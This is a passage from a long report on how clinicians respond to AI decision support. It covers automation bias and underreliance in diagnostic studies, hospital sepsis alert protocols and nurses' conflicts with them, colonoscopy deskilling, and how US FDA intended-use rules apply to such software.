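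That figure includes mistakes the doctors might have made without the AI. When the suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched the AI's mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40 percent). The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study is too small to rule out that showing wrong suggestions had no effect. Doctors with the AI included the right diagnosis among their top three more often (74.6 percent, against 62.3 percent without it). One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

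### Experience, confidence and difficulty

Two studies compare radiologists with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one of them, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

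Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine radiologists with commercial software that looks for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read 20 scans once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software had flagged an aneurysm that was not there in ten of the scans. The last column of the table gives the share of readings in which the radiologist was certain that the falsely flagged artery was clear.

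| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right or wrong suggestion | Arteries confidently judged clear without AI or with a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% or 19.8% | 63% or 23% |
| Intermediate | 81.3% or 24.8% | 60% or 47% |
| Most | 82.3% or 45.5% | 63% or 63% |

In both studies, wrong advice affected experienced readers less, but the benefit of experience differed greatly. False flags did not affect the most experienced readers of brain scans, while the most experienced readers of mammograms still lost nearly 37 percentage points of accuracy. The brain-scan study had only three readers at each level of experience, so the lack of effect among experts is a tentative finding. The mammography figures, like those of Qazi and colleagues, compare bad advice with good advice, so they include the loss of useful help.

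With the aneurysm software, the novices recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false findings, compared with 9 without it. They also found every real aneurysm with the software, but missed nearly a third without it. A hospital that withheld the software from novices because of the false alarms would therefore miss more aneurysms.

Experience may also reduce trust in good advice. In the ear study, professors accepted the software's recommendation in 66 percent of disagreements, compared with 84 percent for senior residents and 80 percent for junior residents. But the professors were not clearly better than senior residents at knowing when to reject it. When professors rejected the recommendation, they reached the right diagnosis only 42 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for senior residents and about 17 percent for junior residents.

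The link between clinicians' confidence and their reliance on AI depends on when confidence is measured. In the pathology study, specialists who had felt sure of an estimate when working alone later relied slightly less on the AI, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who felt sure while looking at the AI's estimate had relied on it more. Perhaps confidence made them less careful, or perhaps adopting the AI's figure made them confident. In either case, a doctor's certainty after seeing the advice is not evidence of an independent judgment. In the study by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' general attitudes toward AI nor its perceived reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

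Time pressure had a mixed effect. Rosbach and colleagues gave the specialists ten seconds for half of the images. The specialists changed right answers to wrong ones after bad advice equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times in 280. But the resulting errors were larger under the limit, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19, and the specialists gave the AI more weight in general.

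Clinicians have more to gain from AI advice on hard cases because they need more help with them. In the Spanish simulation, the AI raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. Those numbers are probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked difficulty by how well doctors had done without the AI. Cases in which unaided doctors happened to do badly would be ranked as hard, and accuracy on them would then seem to improve with the AI.

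AI software also tends to make mistakes on hard cases. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians did much worse when the AI was wrong, but physicians without AI did about as badly on the same cases, so the drop does not by itself show overreliance. Many of a real system's errors fall on cases the clinician would have gotten wrong anyway, whereas an error that an experimenter plants in an easy case may cause a mistake the clinician would not otherwise have made. Because of this overlap, deference does less additional harm than planted errors suggest, but clinicians are also a poor safeguard against the software's errors, even when they do not defer to it.

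### When no warning appears

Most of these experiments measure errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no suggestion to accept or reject. To study them, researchers need cases in which the software misses a disease, and have to compare how often clinicians find the disease with and without the software.

Kim and colleagues focused their test on false flags rather than missed aneurysms, but the readers' comments about misses are worrying. Many assumed that the makers of a commercial product must have tuned it to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. Some said having the AI encouraged complacency. The software also cut average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. This is a benefit if the radiologists saved time on arteries that needed little attention, but a danger if they stopped looking carefully wherever the software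 had marked nothing.

In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug because a label suggested that it would not work well. As with an omission, a patient who needed treatment did not get it. But here the AI had displayed advice, whereas a sepsis monitor that detects no problem gives no alert.

Field data provide only limited evidence of how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the software 84 percent of the time when it reported a clot and 97 percent of the time when it reported none. Most scans presumably show no clot, so the software could have been right in nearly all the cases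 where radiologists agreed that there was none.

### Clinicians also reject good advice

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. This is strong evidence that clinicians don't simply do what computers tell them, but the override rate doesn't show how many warnings should have been dismissed. Wrong alerts can still do harm, and *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which they led to more prescribing errors overall.

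Studies that measure the quality of the advice provide better evidence of underreliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases using the usual reference sources, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had access to it missed most of its potential benefit. Some may have disregarded good answers, while others may not have asked questions that would produce them.

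Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, which is a mistake when both come from the same image. If a shadow on the scan resembles a tumor, it may mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be.

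The clinicians in the ear study showed the same reluctance. They rejected the software's advice 104 times and reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of those cases. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported in August 2026 that about three quarters of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. The magazine also said the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. This fits the ear professors' lower acceptance rate, and suggests that experienced clinicians are protected from wrong advice partly by a general reluctance to take advice.

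### Why the same clinicians might do both

One reason for the difference is how often the advice is right. Most sepsis flags are false alarms, so staff have good reason to doubt each one. In the experiments, participants had reason to expect good advice. The mammography readers saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first error, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correctly detected aneurysms before the test. A clinician who sensibly trusts a tool according to its record could therefore seem skeptical when responding to sepsis flags but gullible in the experiments.

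Effort also affects whether clinicians follow the computer's advice. A doctor who has already chosen a drug can dismiss a warning with a click, but obeying it means finding a different drug. A suggested diagnosis can be accepted immediately, but rejecting it with good reason means going back through the case. Checking a tumor-cell percentage properly would mean counting cells. In each situation, clinicians commonly do what is easier, whether that is ignoring the computer or following it. *Black Box Warning* makes part of this argument when it attributes automation bias to people's preference for the least demanding line of thought.

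Legal and professional pressures can also make AI advice harder to reject. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged aneurysm for legal reasons even if they doubted it existed. Another said referring physicians become uneasy about positive AI findings and expect radiologists to justify a different opinion. Radiologists under these pressures may follow the software's advice even when they have correctly judged it to be wrong.

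Whether clinicians asked for the advice may also matter. Prescribing warnings interrupt doctors who think they have finished deciding, whereas the physicians in Pakistan chose to consult ChatGPT, presumably because they wanted help. This explanation is plausible but has less support. The American physicians in the 2024 trial could also consult a model when they liked, and they gained almost nothing from it. None of these studies gave clinicians the same advice and varied only whether they had asked for it.

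Overreliance and underreliance can come from the same habit. The pathology specialists tended to settle about halfway between their own first estimate and the AI's. Suppose a specialist estimates 20 percent tumor cells, the AI says 40, and the specialist settles on 30. If the truth is 20, the specialist relied too much on the AI and moved a correct estimate above the 25 percent line. If the truth is 40, the specialist relied too little on it and made only half the needed correction. Telling clinicians to trust AI less would reduce the first error but increase the second.

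### Would the results hold with real patients?

Most of this evidence comes from written cases, stored images and actors, which is the main objection to it. Participants could not harm a patient, and they might have been more careful if they could. They also could not re-examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, as doctors do to catch mistakes. And the researchers often made errors common, in 12 of 40 suggestions or 3 of 6 cases, so the total number of mistakes is weak evidence about a tool that is wrong once in a hundred times.

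Experiments could just as easily overstate how often clinicians reject wrong advice. Participants know they are being watched. They usually have one task, no interruptions and a fair amount of time; the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case. Frequent errors in an experiment may also put them on guard, whereas a tool that is nearly always right gives clinicians little reason to keep checking. A study that lasts an afternoon can't show how months of use affect clinicians' habits.

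Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so evidence from practice depends on errors that software makes on its own. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent it led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The acceptance rate is close to the 30 percent in the ear study, though the two tasks are so different that the similarity may be a coincidence. The electrocardiogram study does show that clinicians miss some errors even when the consequences for patients are real.

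Two studies of routine care are more reassuring. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. They called back about the same share of women for more tests, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. If they had followed the AI's false flags indiscriminately, they would probably have called back more women. The study was not randomized, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, and recall rates do not measure how many cancers both the AI and the radiologist missed.

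*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which real patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot were practically indistinguishable, which the paper calls compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt its assessments. That claim is too strong, because if the chatbot's assessments resembled what physicians usually write, the notes would be similar whether physicians copied the assessments or made their own. The comparison also does not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter for automation bias.

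The embolism data come closest to showing what happens over time. Radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the software's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots and others almost none. The overall decline could mean that radiologists learned that the software was usually right, or that they gradually stopped checking. Follow-up scans do little to distinguish between these explanations. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software had not reported, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot in 54 percent of later scans within 30 days. Some of those diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots.

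## How do hospital routines turn advice into a decision?

A hospital can decide in advance who receives an AI output, what they must do next and who may make an exception, rather than leave clinicians to judge how much the output matters. Under such rules, a nurse may act on a sepsis alert while privately thinking it is wrong. The software then drives the patient's care, but this isn't automation bias, because the nurse's judgment hasn't changed.

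### How a risk score becomes an alert

Epic Systems, an electronic health record company, makes one of the most widely used sepsis models in American hospitals. The model scores a patient's risk from 0 to 100. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examines its use at four US health systems, where the software recalculated the score every 15 minutes for emergency and admitted patients. The score does not specify a test or treatment. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert and attaches an action to it, such as a screening by the bedside nurse, a team meeting, a place on a watchlist or the start of a treatment pathway.

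The same score can therefore lead to different care at different hospitals. To flag 60 percent of sepsis cases before onset, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have to set it at 37. At those thresholds, a patient who scored 25 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Epic could hardly give all its customers the same guidance on how much a score of 25 should matter.

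Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an outside test of it from the University of Michigan. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that the model performed far worse there than Epic had reported and raised an unacceptable number of false alarms. They also mention a small randomized trial in which patients did better with the score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

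One weakness of the first version was that it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of a decision the doctor had already made, too late to inform it.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Its inputs include laboratory values, vital signs and nurses' recorded assessments, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 227,091 hospital encounters, Wong and colleagues found that this version scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the same scale, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. It scored nearly as well (0.80 to 0.90) when they counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis). As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second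 version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first.

False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

Hospital routines can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if an organ was failing and clinicians had both taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert leads clinicians to do both, a doubtful case may count as sepsis, and the alert will seem correct. The researchers acknowledge this problem but found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small at their sites. It could be much larger at a hospital that requires cultures and antibiotics after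 every alert.

### Alerts that come with orders

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where a protocol required nurses to respond to a sepsis alert by taking the patient's vital signs and starting intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, a nurse, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the alert appeared. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told him to follow the protocol. Hart then noticed the woman's dialysis catheter, which meant that her kidneys were not working properly, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that would raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

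The flag may well have been right, since a patient can have sepsis and also have kidneys that can't handle a large volume of fluid. The mistake was a rule that led directly from the flag to fluids, and a more accurate model would not have prevented it. This is Hart's account, however. The hospital would not discuss the case, and a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its teams' judgment.

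Rank also mattered. The charge nurse passed the protocol's instruction to someone with less authority, who could refuse to give the fluids but could not prescribe anything else. The patient got a different treatment because a physician happened to be within earshot.

Nurses sometimes have to take the software's warnings to a more senior colleague. At Duke, a system called Sepsis Watch sent alerts to iPads that nurses monitored. The nurses were supposed to call an emergency doctor immediately about every high-risk patient, and *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that they ran into problems when they did. The protocol gave them no obvious way to drop a warning they doubted, and they still had to persuade a doctor when they believed it.

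### Refusing takes more work than accepting

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report in which Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described another conflict. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukemia, but said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception. She drew blood for a test, which added to the patient's costs and carried some risk of infection, and the result was negative.

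A negative result doesn't prove that the test was a mistake. If most flags are false alarms, most follow-up tests will be negative even under a sensible policy. But following the alert was easier than declining it, because Beebe could follow it alone but needed a second person's approval to decline it.

UC Davis disputes part of this account. It told the Journal that the protocols are recommended, not required, and that a nurse who strongly disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. Even under that policy, a nurse may reasonably treat a recommended test as compulsory if skipping it means calling a busy physician.

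The design of an alert can also make refusal harder. In the San Diego emergency departments that Boussina and colleagues studied, a sepsis alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient at high risk. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or testing is already under way, or that they will notify a physician immediately. If the nurse suspects no infection, the alert can return after 8 hours, while either of the other answers silences it for 12. Checking again on a patient who has had no workup makes medical sense, but it also means that a nurse can get a longer break from the alert by escalating. A nurse who answers that no infection is suspected also records a judgment that could later prove wrong.

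An older alert at UCLA Health, which used fixed rules instead of a trained model, rewarded treatment more directly. UCLA Health's *ED Nurses—Sepsis BPA* (2017), a tip sheet for staff, explains that the alert would not appear once someone had ordered sepsis fluids or the "sepsis bundle", a standard set of tests and treatments. It makes sense not to warn staff about patients they are already treating, but this also made ordering treatment a reliable way to stop the warnings.

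Clinicians may accept advice because they have no time to examine it. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, argue that if nobody could assess the factors behind a recommendation within a reasonable clinical time frame, the software performs "decision substitution", even if the vendor sells it as decision support. Taken literally, this standard is too strict. Hart could see that fluids were dangerous by checking the proposed treatment against the patient, without retracing the model's calculation. But he needed time to look at her, and the protocol's instruction reached him before he had done so. Boussina and colleagues say that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once, which was one reason they sent their alerts to nurses.

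### Blame and compliance rates

Beebe told the Journal that she could have been disciplined if she had overridden the alert and been wrong. UC Davis says it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless their conduct is "blatantly against standards of care". A nurse might still worry about that exception, since a decision is easier to call blatantly wrong once a patient has died.

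Fear of blame can lead people to act on alerts that they correctly believe are probably false. Suppose an alert is correct with probability *p*, and a nurse expects blame *B* for ignoring a correct alert and *b* for following a false one. A nurse who cared only about avoiding blame would follow the alert whenever *pB* > (1 − *p*)*b*. If one alert in five is correct, as at one of the four health systems in the Epic study, the nurse would follow it whenever *B* is more than four times *b*. Missing a case of sepsis could easily bring more than four times the blame of an unnecessary blood test.

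The same calculation can justify testing on medical grounds if *B* and *b* stand for harm to the patient. Following a doubtful flag is then good care, whatever the nurse's motive. The problem arises when the choice that protects the nurse from blame is not the one that protects the patient from harm. The fluids themselves endangered Hart's patient, but the protocol required the nurse who withheld them to explain why.

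In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17 percent said they were allowed to override the software, 31 percent said they were not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. So roughly 7 percent of all respondents said both that AI had prompted such a choice and that they were not allowed to override it.

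The survey shows that some nurses feel bound by software, but it is weak evidence of how many are. The union has a stake in the answers, the question asked about treatment and staffing together, and nobody checked whether the nurses' judgment was better than the algorithm's. Beebe is also a union representative, but her employer's conclusion supported her complaint about the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs. She had said that it gave vague alerts and little information that nurses didn't already have. UC Davis Health tried it for about a year and decided not to adopt it, saying that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

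Performance measures put a different kind of pressure on staff. In San Diego, the sepsis bundle includes lactate tests, blood cultures before antibiotics, antibiotics within three hours, and 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Boussina and colleagues found that 53.4 percent of patients received the whole bundle with the alert, compared with an expected 48.4 percent without it. The share who received the fluids within three hours of septic shock or low blood pressure was 59.3 percent, compared with an expected 53.9 percent.

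A higher rate is good if most of these patients need fluids. But Hart's patient also had low blood pressure, and such a measure would count withholding fluids from her as a failure unless it made an exception for her kidneys. A manager whose performance depends on the rate has a reason to discourage refusals, including correct ones. The San Diego study doesn't indicate that managers there did so.

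### Patients who don't get a flag

A hospital that organizes its work around alerts also affects the patients who have none. In the Epic study, the chosen threshold missed 40 percent of the sepsis cases the researchers could assess. They had to exclude other cases because the model could not produce a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these excluded cases made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. With them included, alerts at that threshold would have come before onset in only about 42 percent of Michigan's cases. The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, so many of them probably already looked ill, and staff would not have needed software to notice them.

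Patients the software doesn't flag are in more danger if responding to alerts takes up time when a nurse might have noticed them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. But hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that its care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its systems continuously. Mitchell's figure is an estimate, but the policy would redirect nurses' attention whatever the exact rate. The software would then set the order in which patients get attention, as stroke triage software is designed to do.

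Attempts to reduce false alarms can make the absence of an alert harder to interpret. The San Diego model, COMPOSER, labels a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data are too unlike its training data. Its developers report that this cut false alarms by 75 percent. But a nurse who sees no alert can't assume that the model classified the patient as safe, because it may have labeled the case indeterminate.

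### When acting on alerts helps patients

Hospitals may still have good reason to let alerts drive care. COMPOSER predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. UC San Diego Health introduced it in two emergency departments in December 2022, and Boussina and colleagues compared the next five months with the previous two years. Among 1,152 patients with sepsis after the launch, 9.5 percent died in the hospital. They estimated that 11.4 percent would have died without the alert, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths.

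The study was not randomized, and much of the estimated benefit depends on a forecast. The death rate fell by 0.8 points from 10.3 percent before the launch. The other 1.1 points of the estimated benefit come from a statistical model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. That is plausible because the five months ran from December to April, and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study also did not examine how the alert affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, although in earlier work only about one in five alerts was correct.

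If the benefit is real, it probably came from prompt action. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a physician immediately. The study's estimates imply that a typical 80-year-old man received antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse gave that answer, and 14.5 hours after if the nurse suspected no infection. Some of that gap must reflect the nurses' own judgment, since they would escalate the patients who looked sickest.

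San Diego's routine also differed from the one Hart described. The health system asked nurses to respond to the alert, and they did about 94 percent of the time, but the alert did not commit them to a treatment. They saw the main reasons for the score and could answer that they suspected no infection. Before anyone used the model's output in care, the health system spent about six months preparing, during which it surveyed nurses and had physicians review the output. A hospital can therefore ask someone to look at every flagged patient without deciding in advance what that person must do.

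An organized response may also account for most of the benefit, whatever triggers it. Our Lady of the Lake Health in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, replaced its sepsis alerts with two questions for emergency nurses. According to HealthLeaders, nurses record whether the patient's mental state has changed and whether, in their judgment, the patient may have an infection. The system then checks clinical data to help decide whether to start the sepsis protocol. AONL's *Nurse-led sepsis protocol saves time, lives* reports a 39 percent drop in sepsis deaths. AONL is an association of nurse leaders, and the nursing chief who introduced the protocol is a member. A drop in deaths at one hospital could also have other causes. But the example suggests that a fast, standard response to sepsis can begin with a nurse's judgment.

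COMPOSER's successor, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, automates more of the clinician's reasoning. When a score falls in an uncertain range, the system uses a language model to assess 19 conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. Doctors make the same comparison when they ask whether a flag could have another explanation. They may have less reason to make it themselves if the software has already done so.

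### Losing the ability to disagree

Software can inform a decision only if someone can make that decision without it. A clinician who stops practicing a task may gradually lose the ability to do it unaided, and the software's role would then grow without any change in protocol.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the day. It compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three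 months before and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. Comparison with earlier months suggests that doctors did worse without the software than they used to, and no better with it. Comparing only AI days with AI-free days would miss any such decline and make the software appear to help by about 3 points. Experiments that hide an output at random have the same weakness.

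The drop may have other causes. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The patients may have differed in ways that Budzyń and colleagues could not adjust for. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination did not change.

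Three months is a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practiced for an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI. A lapse of attention is no better for the patient than a loss of skill, but it would be easier to reverse.

The journal published several replies. In one letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who no longer need to search for every polyp might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need if the software is absent or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. They cite an experiment in which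 doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that they had meant their study only to generate hypotheses.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7 percent of examinations before they had the software, 31.5 percent while they used it and 30.0 percent after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the software is removed.

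That explanation does not fit a third study. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one center for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. This result is hard to interpret because ordinary learning over such a long period could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also notes that the team included developers of the software. Together, the three studies show that skill loss is a real possibility in colonoscopy, but not that it is usual.

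They also concern doctors who had learned to work without AI. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. This is one trainer's impression, but if he is right, some clinicians may never develop the judgment that their experienced colleagues could lose.

### From display to standing order

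San Diego's sepsis score passes through several steps before it affects a patient. The table shows the first four. The fifth, a standing order that lets nurses begin tests or treatment without asking a physician, is not part of the San Diego study but resembles the protocols that Hart and Beebe described.

| Step | What happens | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The software writes the score and its main reasons into the patient's record every hour | Read it or ignore it |
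| Alert | A high score produces a warning when the nurse opens the chart | Choose one of three answers, or leave without choosing |
| Escalation | The nurse notifies a physician immediately | Discuss whether the patient may have sepsis |
| Order | The physician orders tests, antibiotics or fluids | Decide against any of them |
| Standing order | Nurses start tests or fluids whenever the alert appears | Ask permission not to |

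Under N12, an output at the "inform" level does not trigger prompt action. A score in the patient's record can meet that test. An alert that requires only a click arguably does too, because the click changes nothing for the patient. But if the alert leads a nurse to contact a physician immediately, the output no longer counts as "inform." This is true even though the physician can disagree with it, because the "drive" level already assumes that a clinician is involved.

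The standing order comes two steps later. By then, the hospital has decided for all flagged patients what a physician would otherwise decide for each. If staff start treatment on the flag alone, they are using it much like a diagnosis. A hospital that checked for a change of role only when someone proposed a standing order would miss the earlier change. But that change would not be hard to find, because the alert threshold, the list of recipients and the expected response are settings or written policies that anyone with access can read.

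## Does US device law go by the maker's claims or by actual use?

US device law goes by the use the maker intends. If a hospital tells its nurses to start treatment whenever a sepsis flag appears, the software's legal status probably stays the same even though its role in care has changed. The maker's claims are the usual evidence of intent, but the FDA may also consider the product's design, how the company sells it and how people use it. Because clinicians' behavior counts only as evidence of the maker's intent, the FDA can do more about a company that contradicts its own label than about a hospital that ignores the label.

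### How the FDA establishes intended use

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", in the treatment or prevention of disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. The same program can therefore be a device if one company sells it to detect sepsis but not if another sells it to teach statistics. A device's intended use also determines what the FDA has to authorize.

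The current eCFR text of 21 CFR 801.4, an FDA regulation titled *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labeling. Because the test is objective, a company can't settle the intended use by describing its own state of mind. In one criminal trial that the FDA cites, the judge told jurors to decide what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information.

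Evidence of intent can include what the company and its representatives say or write, the product's "design or composition", and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that does not appear in its labeling or advertising.

When the FDA last amended its intended-use regulation, some commenters asked it to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused, explaining in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021) that a company could otherwise avoid regulation by omitting a claim that revealed the intended use or by making a false one. For example, a Minnesota shop had sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked "not for human consumption". The sellers knew customers bought it as a drug, and a jury convicted them of distributing misbranded drugs.

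Actual use has also helped to show that a product is a device. In a 1992 case in Puerto Rico, a maker of latex gloves argued that it did not intend them for medical procedures. The court concluded that the gloves were devices, noting that the maker's only customer, the US government, bought gloves solely for medical use. The FDA also cites a 1976 House report on the law that created modern device regulation. The report allowed the government to consider "use of a product in determining whether or not it is a device".

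These precedents don't make actual use decisive. In both cases the seller denied that the product was medical, and customers' behavior showed that the denial was not credible. A company that sells a sepsis flag with an accurate label is in a different position when a hospital starts to rely on it too much.

### What the 2021 amendment changed

The last sentence of the regulation's earlier version seemed to require a maker who knew of another use for its device to provide labeling for that use. Read literally, it put companies in an impossible position, because if doctors used a device off-label, its maker would have to supply instructions for a use the FDA had never authorized.

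The FDA proposed a revision in 2015, but its 2017 final rule kept the knowledge provision. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, this "set off a firestorm". The FDA delayed the 2017 rule, which never took effect, and replaced it with one that took effect on September 1, 2021. The new rule deletes the knowledge provision and adds that a firm is not regarded as intending an unapproved new use of an authorized device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using it that way.

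One commenter asked the FDA to delete the word "solely," so that knowledge would not count even in combination with other evidence. Another wanted only promotional activities to count. The agency rejected both suggestions and wrote that "direct promotion of the use is not necessary to establish intended use."

The FDA's 2020 proposal gave examples of how it would judge whether a company intends a new use for its product. Suppose a company sells a drug approved only for adults and notices from its sales data that many children's practices are ordering it. If the company doesn't direct its sales staff to those practices, knowing about the orders is not enough to show a new intended use. But if its representatives repeatedly visit a doctor whose patients fall outside the approved group, and bring large amounts of free samples, the visits are relevant evidence of a new intended use.

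A device's design can count in the same way. The proposal mentions a stent sized for a procedure other than the one on its label, and a device that contains diagnostic software although its stated purpose does not include diagnosis. Extra code is not always a problem, however. In the final rule, the FDA explained that it may not review a software function that the maker has locked. The maker must get any necessary authorization before unlocking it.

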